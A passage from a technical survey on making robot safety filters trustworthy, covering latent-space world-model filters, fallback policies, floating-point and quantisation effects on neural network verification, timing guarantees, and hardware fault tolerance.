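|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | Taxiing aircraft | 32 ms | 100 ms |
| Barrier monitor | Satellite approach | under 16 ms | 100 ms |
| Local extension of a certificate | Drone race | 126 ms | 100 ms |
| ACoFi | Robot arm | 17 ms | 67 ms |

The drone's program is too slow on average for its control rate, and a drone in flight cannot wait for the result as a simulation can. Storing the coarse certificate in advance would save time, but recovery steps alone took 158 ms. The barrier monitor's guarantee of 1.5 s of warning requires every check to finish on time, so a low average is not enough.

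### Filters that work on learned image representations

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe with positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for these cases. An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts how the robot's actions will change this state. Together, the two networks form a world model. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and reinforcement learning then trains a safety value function on runs that the world model generates.

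On a physical robot arm, this filter corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled sweets from an open bag. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution gives assurance only relative to the data that the world model and the classifier learned from.

The encoder may also leave out information the filter needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a filter on a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time.

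Runtime monitoring cannot always catch such a failure. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that for some systems, no monitor that uses only the latent state and the robot's commands can distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one. In one example, a cart balances a pole on a track, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but discards the cart's position. Two runs with identical latent states left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 s and 9.0 s. The world model predicted the latent state equally well in both, so checking its predictions would not have helped.

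A guarantee for the latent state can carry over to the physical robot under stronger conditions. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive such conditions for barrier functions in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, with an allowance for the world model's error. Mootz and colleagues add a second allowance for how much safety can vary among physical states that share a latent state. This allowance stays finite if, for example, the discarded quantities settle on their own.

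Both allowances were estimated for 60 learned encoders of the cart and pole. A usable safe set remained for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to preserve the cart's position, and for none of the other 30. These estimates came from sampled runs, so they do not certify anything. They also required the true physical state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration to set a filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. The paper compares three encoders in a test with a ball in a maze and a movable block that appears only in the camera image. The resulting filters all accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall.

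| Where the safety labels enter | Dangerous actions involving the block that the filter accepts | Safe actions that the filter refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier added to a finished world model | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Training of the world model itself | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first two filters met the overall target even though their latent states had lost most of the information about the block. A separate safety encoder was the best choice in this test. But the 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to the actions a planner chooses. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal limits on the errors of both the world model and the failure classifier during planning, which gives a probabilistic form of safety.

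Cao and Bansal instead adapt to the world model's errors as they appear. Their filter measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the next image. It then uses the lowest safety value within a similar distance of the next prediction. The filter reacted to the slippery area in time. In tests on a robot arm tipping a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images, it prevented about twice as many failures as the best alternative. Each step took about 40 ms, fast enough for the arm's 15 control steps a second. Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

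### Choosing what to do after a failed check

A failed check is easiest to deal with before the robot moves. A delivery robot standing in an empty room can wait instead of starting. Hu's trusted-region check runs at the start of an encounter, but the car is usually moving by then, so if the check fails, the car needs a response other than staying put. An early check is also useful only if its result covers the whole manoeuvre, whereas GUARDIAN's result covers only the next step.

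Handing over to a person takes time. If an operator needs 2 s to take over the corridor robot at 3 m/s, the robot travels 6 m before it starts to brake and 8.25 m before it stops. A barrier monitor would have to look 3.7 s ahead to give enough warning. The filter also still needs a fallback policy to keep the robot safe until the operator responds.

The right fallback depends on the failure. Stopping works for the corridor robot if it has enough room, but the taxiing aircraft's best response was a hard turn. Leaving the pan of wax on the hotplate causes the failure, so the arm has to lift the pan. For some failures, the fallback has to begin well before anything looks wrong. Nakamura and colleagues point out that once the arm has pulled up the bottom of an open bag too quickly, slowing down will not prevent the spill.

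A more conservative filter lets the robot keep working, but its safe set is usually smaller, and the robot may already be outside it. At 2 m/s, the corridor robot needs a gap of 1 m if the person stands still, but just over 3 m if the person might walk towards it. If a check shows that the person might move when the gap is already down to 2 m, the more conservative filter can no longer guarantee safety. The check therefore has to happen while the gap is still above 3 m, and its result has to remain valid as the robot moves closer.

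Too much caution can also leave the robot stuck. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, UNISafe, an earlier filter that treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe, had the fewest failures under changed conditions. But it triggered the fallback so often that the arm frequently stalled before finishing its task. A stall is much better than a collision, but someone still has to restart the arm and may have to reach into its workspace to do it.

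### Why the fallback needs its own proof

All of these choices depend on the fallback working from the state where the check fails. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi does not certify its fallback policy. It only decides when that policy is probably safer than the task policy. If both policies are unsafe in a given state, a better threshold cannot make either one safe.

For the ball in the maze, Mootz and colleagues state that designers need to prove that, from every state the filter treats as recoverable, the fallback avoids failure and brings the system into a failure-free set of states and keeps it there. If this holds, refusing an action always keeps the system recoverable. Their fallback was braking, and in 2,500 simulated runs the ball came to rest and touched nothing afterwards. That is good evidence for this simulator, but not a proof for every state.

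*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter at runtime by simulating the fallback from the current state. This avoids having to verify a network, but the simulation must be long enough to include the fallback's worst moment, unless it ends in a set already known to be invariant. For the corridor robot, that means simulating until it stops, when the gap is smallest.

The fallback should also depend as little as possible on whatever caused the check to fail. If the camera image is unreliable, a fallback that steers by the same image may fail too. Full braking can work without an image if the robot starts braking early enough. Designers can also run the fallback on separate hardware so that a fault in the main computer does not disable it.

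## Matching the proof to the arithmetic on the robot

When the fallback runs on separate hardware, the two processors can compute different outputs from the same weights. Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, but the robot runs a program that stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Before delivery, engineers also export the network to another file format and compile it for the robot's processor. Many also quantise it, replacing its weights with coarser numbers such as 8-bit integers. Any of these steps can change the output, so a proof about the ideal network does not automatically cover the network running on the robot.

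Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can make a proved claim false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found small changes to images that altered a classifier's answer on ordinary hardware, even though a verifier had reported that no small change to those images could. They tried five ways of computing the same type of layer, all available in the PyTorch library. The rounding errors differed among them, so each needed its own counterexamples.

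### Why the order of addition matters

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps the leading 24 binary digits of a number. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore rounds to 2²⁴, so a processor that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Double precision gives 1 in either order, but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

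A network's layers consist mostly of long sums, and programmers rarely choose the order of the terms. A single processor core may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the sum among many threads and may combine the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that the order can depend on the hardware, the software libraries, the available memory and even the number of inputs processed at once. A robot could therefore compute two different values for the same state.

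Verifiers usually read networks from files in a format called ONNX. As Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ONNX does not prescribe the order of arithmetic operations. The file therefore does not fully specify the arithmetic that the robot performs.

### Bounding the ideal network or the deployed one

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is sound for the ideal network if its bounds always contain the exact output, and sound for the deployed network if its bounds contain every output the robot's program could return. Carefully designed verifiers already round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but this only ensures soundness for the ideal network.

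Suppose the robot evaluates the sum above from left to right and gets 0. A verifier that follows the same order finds that 2²⁴ + 1 lies between two representable numbers, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and keeps both as bounds. After the subtraction, its bounds are 0 and 2, which contain both the exact answer and the robot's. A verifier that subtracts first doesn't round, so both its bounds are 1. These bounds are correct for the ideal network but exclude the robot's answer. More precision would not help, since exact arithmetic also returns 1.

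Szász and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Interval bounds cover the robot's output if the verifier uses the robot's number format and the same fixed order of operations. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the bounds can miss some of the robot's possible outputs. A verifier could get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the lowest result, but simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Linear bound propagation has the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants it reduces to interval arithmetic. None of the verifiers they tested covered every deployment.

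### Fixing the arithmetic and adding a margin

Designers can close the gap in three steps:

1. Fix the number format, the library and the order of operations, and state them with the safety claim.
2. Bound how far rounding can move the network's output from its exact value.
3. Prove the safety condition with a margin large enough to absorb that error.

The first step includes the compiler and its settings. Many processors can fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, and some compilers do this by default. Changing the compiler or processor therefore requires checking the assumptions again.

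The mathematical library matters most for networks with smooth activation functions. ReLU involves no rounding, but functions such as tanh and sine come from the library, and Manino and colleagues note that their behaviour in C depends on the implementation. Rounding can even make an increasing function decrease in places. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

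For the second step, there is a standard formula. When a program adds up n products, the result differs from the exact sum by at most γ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where

γ = nu/(1 − nu).

Here u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single rounding, not the control. The formula requires nu < 1 and omits the tiny extra errors that occur with numbers close to zero. The table gives γ for a sum of 64 terms. The last column assumes that the terms belong to the last layer of the corridor robot's value network and that their absolute values total 20 m.

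| Format | Unit roundoff u | γ for 64 terms | Largest error in the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 2⁻⁵³ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | negligible |
| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 mm |
| Half precision | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.03 | 65 cm |

The single-precision error is far smaller than the 20 cm by which a distance sensor might be wrong, but the half-precision error is more than a quarter of the robot's stopping distance at 3 m/s.

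Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a slightly tighter version of the formula and notes that the bound holds whatever order the program adds the products in. Designers who cannot fix the order can therefore use it, although the bound is looser. It only covers programs that add up those products. Some fast routines for image networks, such as Winograd convolution, change more of the calculation than the order of addition, and Jia and Rinard note that Winograd has larger rounding errors than the other methods they tried.

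The formula bounds the error relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values, not to the result, so the bound can exceed the result when large terms cancel. In 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the absolute values sum to about 33.6 million, so the formula permits an error of about 6, although the exact result is 1.

How designers apply the margin in the third step depends on the filter. Suppose rounding can change the computed V by at most e, and the filter passes an action only when the computed value of the next state is at least e. The exact value is then at least zero, so the proof about the ideal network applies. In half precision, the corridor robot would have to keep an extra 65 cm away from people. If the fallback policy is also a network, its commands also contain rounding errors, which the proof can treat as a small disturbance.

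A filter that enforces a barrier condition needs twice the margin. The filter has to require a computed left side of at least e to guarantee that the exact left side of the inequality is non-negative. Rounding can also lower the computed value by up to e, so the verifier has to prove that some control gives an exact left side of at least 2e. In the one-variable example with the weak actuator and a safe set from −0.7 to 0.7, the smallest left side was 0.05. If the robot computes it as a 64-term sum whose absolute terms total 1, then 2e is about 0.000008 in single precision, well below 0.05. In half precision, 2e is about 0.065, which is more than 0.05, so the proof fails. The largest valid set has zero margin, so it tolerates no rounding error.

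Rounding can also change the gradient of a ReLU barrier. If a unit's input is within rounding error of zero, the robot may compute the wrong sign and use the slope from the other side of the kink. The output hardly changes, but the gradient can jump, so the verifier has to allow for either slope in a thin band around each kink. Smooth networks avoid the jump, but their results depend on how the math library computes the activation function.

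The error bound also helps find mistakes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how exporting a network can miss branches in the program or change how it prepares its inputs. The verifier may then prove a property of a different network. For example, a value network trained on distances scaled to between 0 and 1 might receive metres on the robot. Engineers can run the delivered program and a high-precision copy of the original on the same states. If the outputs differ by more than the bound, there is an error besides rounding.

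### How much the rounding allowance costs

A deep network needs a bound that covers all its layers. Murray calculates it one layer at a time:

Dₖ = aₖDₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

Dₖ is the largest possible error after layer k, aₖ is the most that the layer can magnify an error in its input, and bₖ is the rounding error that the layer adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 mm, the largest possible error is 0.07 mm after three layers and about 10 mm after ten. The method also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold, because the formulas are not valid if one does.

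Murray applied this to classifiers. For an input x, let m be the computed lead of the winning class over another class, L the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the input changes, and r the size of the changes to guard against. The usual test is m > Lr. Murray's is

m − Lr − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at x itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within r of x. A program using this test needs only a few milliseconds per input on a laptop.

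The next table gives the share of test inputs that the networks classified correctly and the program certified. The last column shows results for a version of the program that also runs each network in double precision before deployment and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Assuming exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
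| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST, 62 classes) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

In double precision the allowance did not reduce the number of inputs certified, but in half precision the program certified none. The EMNIST network has the same architecture as the one for colour photographs, so network size does not explain the large loss on the photographs. Murray attributes it to the ratio between the size of the inputs and the size of the changes to guard against, which is 207 for the photographs and 35 for EMNIST. A filter that works from a few positions and speeds may therefore lose less than one that works from images, although nobody has yet measured this for a safety filter.

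Where the verifier adds the allowance also matters. Murray adds it once, to the final lead. ERAN, a verifier that uses bound propagation, adds a rounding term to every product, and these terms build up through the layers. In single precision, Murray's version with measurements kept at least 98% of its exact-arithmetic results on four image tasks and 77% on CIFAR-10. ERAN kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1% and 70% on the other four tasks, even in a configuration that undercounted its rounding. For a barrier verifier, which already multiplies uncertain quantities, adding the allowance once at the end looks like the better choice.

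Murray's theory does not yet cover activation functions that round, such as tanh and sine, or special hardware for neural networks. Some of this hardware multiplies in half precision but adds in single precision, which would reduce the 65 cm in the first table considerably. The theory bounds the network's outputs but not its gradients, so it is better suited to filters that compare values of V than to those that enforce a barrier condition.

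### Integer networks

A fixed-point program uses integer arithmetic, storing each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Addition is then exact, so the order doesn't affect the total, provided that no result is too large for the available bits. Jia and Rinard recommended quantised networks for this reason.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes how to give such a network to an SMT solver. Each weight is multiplied by 2ᶠ, where f is the number of binary places to keep, and truncated to an integer. The program adds up the products of weights and inputs, then shifts the total right by f places to restore the scale. With f = 8, a weight of 0.7 becomes 179 and a gap of 2.25 m becomes 576. Their product is 103,104, which the shift turns into 402. This represents 1.570, while the exact product is 1.575. The solver performs the same truncations bit by bit, so its proof applies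 to the integer program and needs no allowance for rounding.

This exactness takes more computation. *Neural Model Checking* had to rearrange its encoding, using shifts and additions in place of many multiplications, because negative numbers slowed the solver significantly in experiments.

Designers also have to verify the network after quantising it. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines the problem in terms of the final quantised network, regardless of how it relates to the original. A proof about the original applies to the quantised network only if someone bounds the difference between the two, which work such as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) aims to do. With 8-bit numbers, that difference can be much larger than ordinary rounding error. For example, rounding a distance of up to 20 m to one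 of 256 values can shift it by almost 4 cm.

Coarse outputs also cause problems. At 3 m/s with a gap of 2.7 m, the corridor robot's barrier filter requires braking of at least 1.7 m/s². If the brakes accept commands only in steps of 0.5 m/s², rounding to the nearest step gives 1.5, which violates the condition, so the program has to round up to 2. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes a related "dead zone", in which a quantised controller cannot make the small corrections needed to reach its target, so a proof of stability has to leave out a small region around the target.

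### Verifying the code itself

Engineers can try to verify the program itself instead of bounding how far it differs from the ideal network. General software verifiers can analyse C code with its exact rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 900 seconds of processor time per task.

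On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. They correctly answered 42% of the tasks about single layers, but only 3% of those about trained controllers, including ones for balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Later versions of ESBMC had mixed results. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

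These tools could check one activation function or a small layer, but they are not ready to verify a whole safety filter. The benchmark also gives some indication of how often rounding changes a verdict. Verifiers had refuted 208 properties for the ideal network, and for two of them, none of the known counterexamples worked on the C program. The study could not make the same comparison for properties that the verifiers had proved, which matter more for safety.

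### Checking the verifier's own arithmetic

Rounding and programming errors can also occur in the verifier. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes two bugs and a rounding flaw in an earlier program for certifying classifiers. For one specially altered network, that program reported that 9,842 of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and safe from small changes. Tobler and colleagues found changes that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of them.

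They wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions and proved its code correct. With exact fractions, preparing the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours. Murray later cut this to under 20 seconds by using double precision for the slowest part and tracking the rounding error.

Proving a large verifier correct is much harder. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as close to infeasible and recommends that the verifier produce a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Designers then need to trust only the checker. Many such proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. For the one-variable barrier with the stronger actuator, a violation at positive x would require both 2 − 1.5x < 0 and x ≤ 1. Multiplying the second inequality by 1.5 and adding it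 to the first gives the false statement 2 < 1.5. The weights 1 and 1.5 are the whole certificate, and the checker can verify them with one line of arithmetic, even though a solver may need hours to find such weights.

That arithmetic should be exact as well. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker in Marabou, a widely used verifier, itself uses rounded numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and whose core has been formally proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions and combines the certificates from successive steps of a proof.

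Checked proofs currently cover fewer cases than unchecked tools and can take much longer. *TorchLean* lets engineers define, run and verify a network inside the proof assistant Lean. On 30 digit-classification tasks, the bounds computed in Lean proved 6, while an unchecked verifier proved 13. In a test with a neural controller, a short search for counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds in Lean with every single-precision rounding modelled explicitly. *TorchLean* can also run networks on graphics processors, but George and colleagues assume, without proof, that those processors agree with the Lean definitions.

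A proof assistant can also connect a property of a network to the safety of the system it controls. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Marabou to check that a network never proposes a dose of antibiotic that would raise the concentration in a patient's blood above a safe level. They then used another proof assistant, Rocq, to prove that this property keeps the concentration safe over any number of doses. An invariance proof for a robot uses the same kind of argument. But Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, and the whole proof uses real numbers. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) predicts that such tools will be able to import checked proofs.

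Even a perfect checker can rule out errors only in the verifier's arithmetic. Murray found that Tobler and colleagues' verified program produced false certificates because it assumes that the network runs without rounding. Designers need both a trustworthy proof and an allowance for the robot's arithmetic. For a filter that runs in single precision, the allowance will usually be small, and designers should try this approach first. An integer network makes more sense when the robot's processor is so limited that they would quantise the filter anyway.

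### Filters from untrusted suppliers

How careful designers must be about rounding depends on who trained the network. Murray tested this with the certificates from Tobler and colleagues' program. For three normally trained classifiers, the false certificates covered only tiny changes to the input, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. A search of the test images found no false certificates at the sizes people normally certify, which are at least 0.14.

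Murray then repeated the search on versions whose weights an adversary had altered. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. This time 24 of those certificates were false at the normal size. For the other two classifiers, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because in exact arithmetic they behave almost identically.

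If a filter's own designers trained it in the normal way, a modest margin may therefore be enough. A millimetre would be generous for the single-precision example in the first table. Calculating the bound is still better, and it takes little effort once the weights are final.

A margin based on experience with other networks offers no protection when the filter comes from an untrusted supplier, so the buyer has to calculate the bound from the actual weights. If the supplier has hidden large terms that cancel, they will still show up in the sum of absolute values, and the required margin will be too large for the proof to succeed. Murray's program certified nothing for the altered classifiers at the normal sizes.

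Testing the filter on a workstation is not a substitute, since Szász and colleagues show that a network can behave normally on one system and arbitrarily differently on another. The buyer should not rely on an unchecked verifier either, because a dishonest supplier would look for bugs that no honest network would trigger. If the calculated bound is too large, the buyer can ask for an integer version and verify that bit by bit, or train a new filter. The buyer also has to make sure that the robot loads the same weights that passed the check.

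## Running the filter on time and intact

A robot can load the right weights, run them with the right arithmetic and still send the filter's output to its motors too late. A processor fault can also change the output, or an attacker can replace the program. A proof about the network doesn't rule out any of these failures, so designers need separate evidence that the filter runs on time and intact.

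### The gap between updates

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the barrier condition, which applies at every instant, assumes a controller that computes and applies its input continuously. A filter instead computes a command and holds it until the next update.

In the earlier one-variable example, ẋ = 0.5x + u, with |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. Suppose a switching filter checks only the current state, every 50 ms. The top speed is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the state can move by up to 0.075 between checks. If the filter lets the task policy continue at x = 0.99, x may be about 1.07 by the next check. To be safe, the filter has to take over at 0.925. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) proves the general rule that the state moves no further than the elapsed time multiplied by the top speed.

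A filter that enforces the barrier condition can add a margin to the condition itself. One way is to subtract the most that the left side of the inequality can change during a hold. In the example with α = 1, this stops the state about 0.11 from the edge, which is more cautious than necessary. Breeden and colleagues get much closer with a different condition. In its least cautious form, it is

B + TḂ − ½T²M ≥ 0,

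where T is the time between updates, Ḃ is the rate of change of B at the update, and M is the fastest rate at which Ḃ itself can fall. The left side is a cautious estimate of B at the end of the hold. In the example, M is about 0.77, and the state can come within about 0.001 of the edge. Updating twice as often halves the first margin but quarters the second.

In a simulation with updates every 0.1 s, Breeden and colleagues tried to steer a wheeled robot through a gap 0.3 units wide between two obstacles. The robot got through with the second kind of margin. With the others, it stopped in front of the gap.

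The stricter condition is useful only if the actuators can satisfy it. Breeden and colleagues prove that they can if T is at most 2m/M and at most 1/α, where m is the smallest value the left side of the original barrier condition takes in the safe set. With the weaker actuator and a safe set from −0.7 to 0.7, m is 0.05, so any interval up to about a quarter of a second works. The largest valid set, from −0.8 to 0.8, has m = 0, so the theorem gives no usable interval for it.

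Conditions that compare values at successive updates must also allow for motion between those updates. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) does this with a constant margin.

### How long the computation can take

All these margins depend on every update arriving on time. To show that updates will meet this deadline, engineers look for the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on given hardware for any input and any initial hardware state. That time, plus the time needed to read the sensors and send the command, must fit within the control interval.

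A ReLU network does almost the same number of operations for every input, but its running time still varies with whether the weights are already in fast memory and what else the processor is doing. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe execution times on modern hardware as having a long tail of rare, very slow runs. A bound on running time has to cover that tail, so it can be far above the usual time.

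Graphics processors make timing analysis harder. Their manufacturers don't publish every detail of how the hardware schedules tasks, and *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) notes that this makes the analysis more pessimistic. Networks that share a graphics processor also compete for its resources, and *DARIS* (2025) describes the resulting worst-case estimates as overly conservative.

The main processor can cause delays too, because it normally starts each job on the graphics processor, waits for the result and sends the command. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured these delays by running five image classifiers 50,000 times each. They reserved one core of the main processor for starting the jobs and loaded the other cores with disk and memory work. One classifier had a median time of 0.83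 ms, but its slowest run took about 98 ms longer than its fastest. For the other four, the difference was 1 to 2.2 ms.

If the corridor robot is moving at 3 m/s and its brake command arrives 98 ms late, it travels another 29 cm before braking. If it had left braking to the last moment, it would hit the person at about 1.1 m/s. A designer who saw only the median might miss this risk and consider a 50 ms interval generous.

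In Sinha and colleagues' design, the main processor launches the program once, and from then on the graphics processor checks for new sensor data and runs the network by itself. Under the same background load, the fastest and slowest runs differed by at most 0.086 ms for all five classifiers. That figure is a measurement, not a proven bound, and the method doesn't control competition for the graphics processor's own cache and memory.

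Designers can also choose hardware that makes the timing analysis easier. *MultiVic* (2025) presents a neural-network processor whose cores work from private memories on a schedule fixed in advance. Only the main memory's response time varies, so engineers can assume its worst case and add the fixed times of the other steps. For a small filter, one reserved core of an ordinary processor may be enough. A network with four inputs and two layers of 64 units needs only about 4,500 multiplications per evaluation.

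A filter can produce correct outputs and still miss its deadlines. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats correctness and timing as independent properties and proposes measuring both together before a device goes on sale.

### Putting missed deadlines into the proof

If designers cannot rule out late answers, they can limit how often they occur and prove safety within that limit. Xu and colleagues use rules such as "never more than one missed deadline in a row" or "at least two deadlines met in every three". The proof also has to specify what happens after a miss. The robot might repeat its last command or send a command of zero, and the late computation might stop or continue into the next interval.

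Their most precise method follows the robot's motion through every pattern of met and missed deadlines that the rule allows. Because the number of patterns can double with each step, the program computes a short run of steps exactly, encloses all the resulting states in a larger set, and continues from that set. Throughout, it tracks how many deadlines in a row the robot has just missed.

Xu and colleagues applied this to a model of a small racing car whose controller runs every 20 ms. When a computation misses its deadline, the controller abandons it and sends zero. They required the car to stay within 0.01 of the path it would follow with no misses. With at most one miss in a row, the bound on the deviation was 0.0070, so the car was safe. With at most two, the bound was 0.0169 and the proof failed, although the car might still stay within the limit because the bound can overestimate the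 deviation. The car passed the usual stability test in both cases, so that test would not have revealed the problem. The method needs a linear model of the motion, and for most robots such a model is only approximate.

The simplest way for a switching filter to allow for missed deadlines is to assume a longer hold. If the robot repeats its last command after a miss and never misses twice in a row, one command can last for two intervals. In the one-variable example, the state can then move 0.15 instead of 0.075, so the filter has to take over at 0.85.

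The best response to a missed deadline depends on the robot. In most of Xu and colleagues' tests, repeating the last command kept the system closer to its intended path than sending zero. But the corridor robot could accelerate towards a person if it repeats the last command, and it coasts towards them if the command is zero. A timer that applies the brakes when no new command arrives is safer than either. It causes some unnecessary stops, but it prevents a late command from causing a collision if the timer is short enough and the safety margin includes its delay.

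### Flipped bits and faulty circuits

Radiation, wear or a low supply voltage can change a value inside the processor. The effect depends mostly on which bit flips. In single precision, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.7 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 2.4 × 10³⁸. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single flip in the highest bits of the weights could make a network's output almost random.

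Integer formats prevent such enormous values, but the errors can be harder to notice. Suppose the corridor robot stores the gap as one of 256 values between 0 and 20 m. If the highest bit flips, a gap of 2 m becomes 12 m, which is also an ordinary distance. A flip in an input or an activation usually lasts for one evaluation, but a flip in a stored weight affects every evaluation until the robot reloads the network.

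Researchers study these effects by injecting faults. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre graphics processor down to its logic gates. They fixed the output of one gate at a time at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect would, and ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 runs finished with wrong results and no warning. In another 28,000, the processor reported an error or the program hung.

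The silent errors corrupted about 600 million values:

| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.01% |

These shares show what silent errors look like, not how often they happen, and a robot's processor may differ from the simulated one. Even so, a safety filter that passes any action with V ≥ 0 will approve everything if a faulty processor always returns zero. Requiring V to exceed a small positive number, as the allowance for rounding already does, avoids this failure. The filter can also periodically evaluate a few test states with known answers, which should reveal many permanent faults.

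Many fault-injection tools flip one bit at a time, but Tung and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of the non-zero errors involved a single bit, so a filter that passes single-bit tests may still be vulnerable to real defects.

Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, injected temporary calculation errors into AI agents, mainly one that plays Minecraft using a language model to plan and a smaller network to control its movements. Both models worked well when at most one bit in ten million was wrong. At higher error rates, up to one in a thousand, the controller tolerated errors much better than the planner. This is encouraging for small control networks, but the test measured whether the agent finished its task, which can take thousands of steps and so gives it time to correct a wrong one. A safety filter that approves a single wrong action may cause a collision.

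The usual protections catch different faults:

| Protection | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects one flipped bit in a stored word and detects two | Wrong results from arithmetic or control circuits | Typically 8 extra bits for every 64 |
| Range checks | Infinities and impossible values | Zeros and other plausible values | Two comparisons per value |
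| Two executions, compared | Errors that affect only one copy | Errors common to both copies | Twice the computation |
| Three executions with a vote | Errors in one copy, which the other two outvote | Errors common to two or more copies | Three times the computation |

The processor that Tung and colleagues simulated already had error-correcting memory. That memory didn't catch the silent errors because the results were wrong before they reached it.

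Range checks can reuse the limits that bound propagation has already produced for every unit during verification. A value outside these limits, after a small allowance for rounding, means that something has failed or that the state is outside the verified region. Such a check would in most states catch a weight that has grown to 10³⁸, but it would not catch a gap that has changed from 2 m to 12 m.

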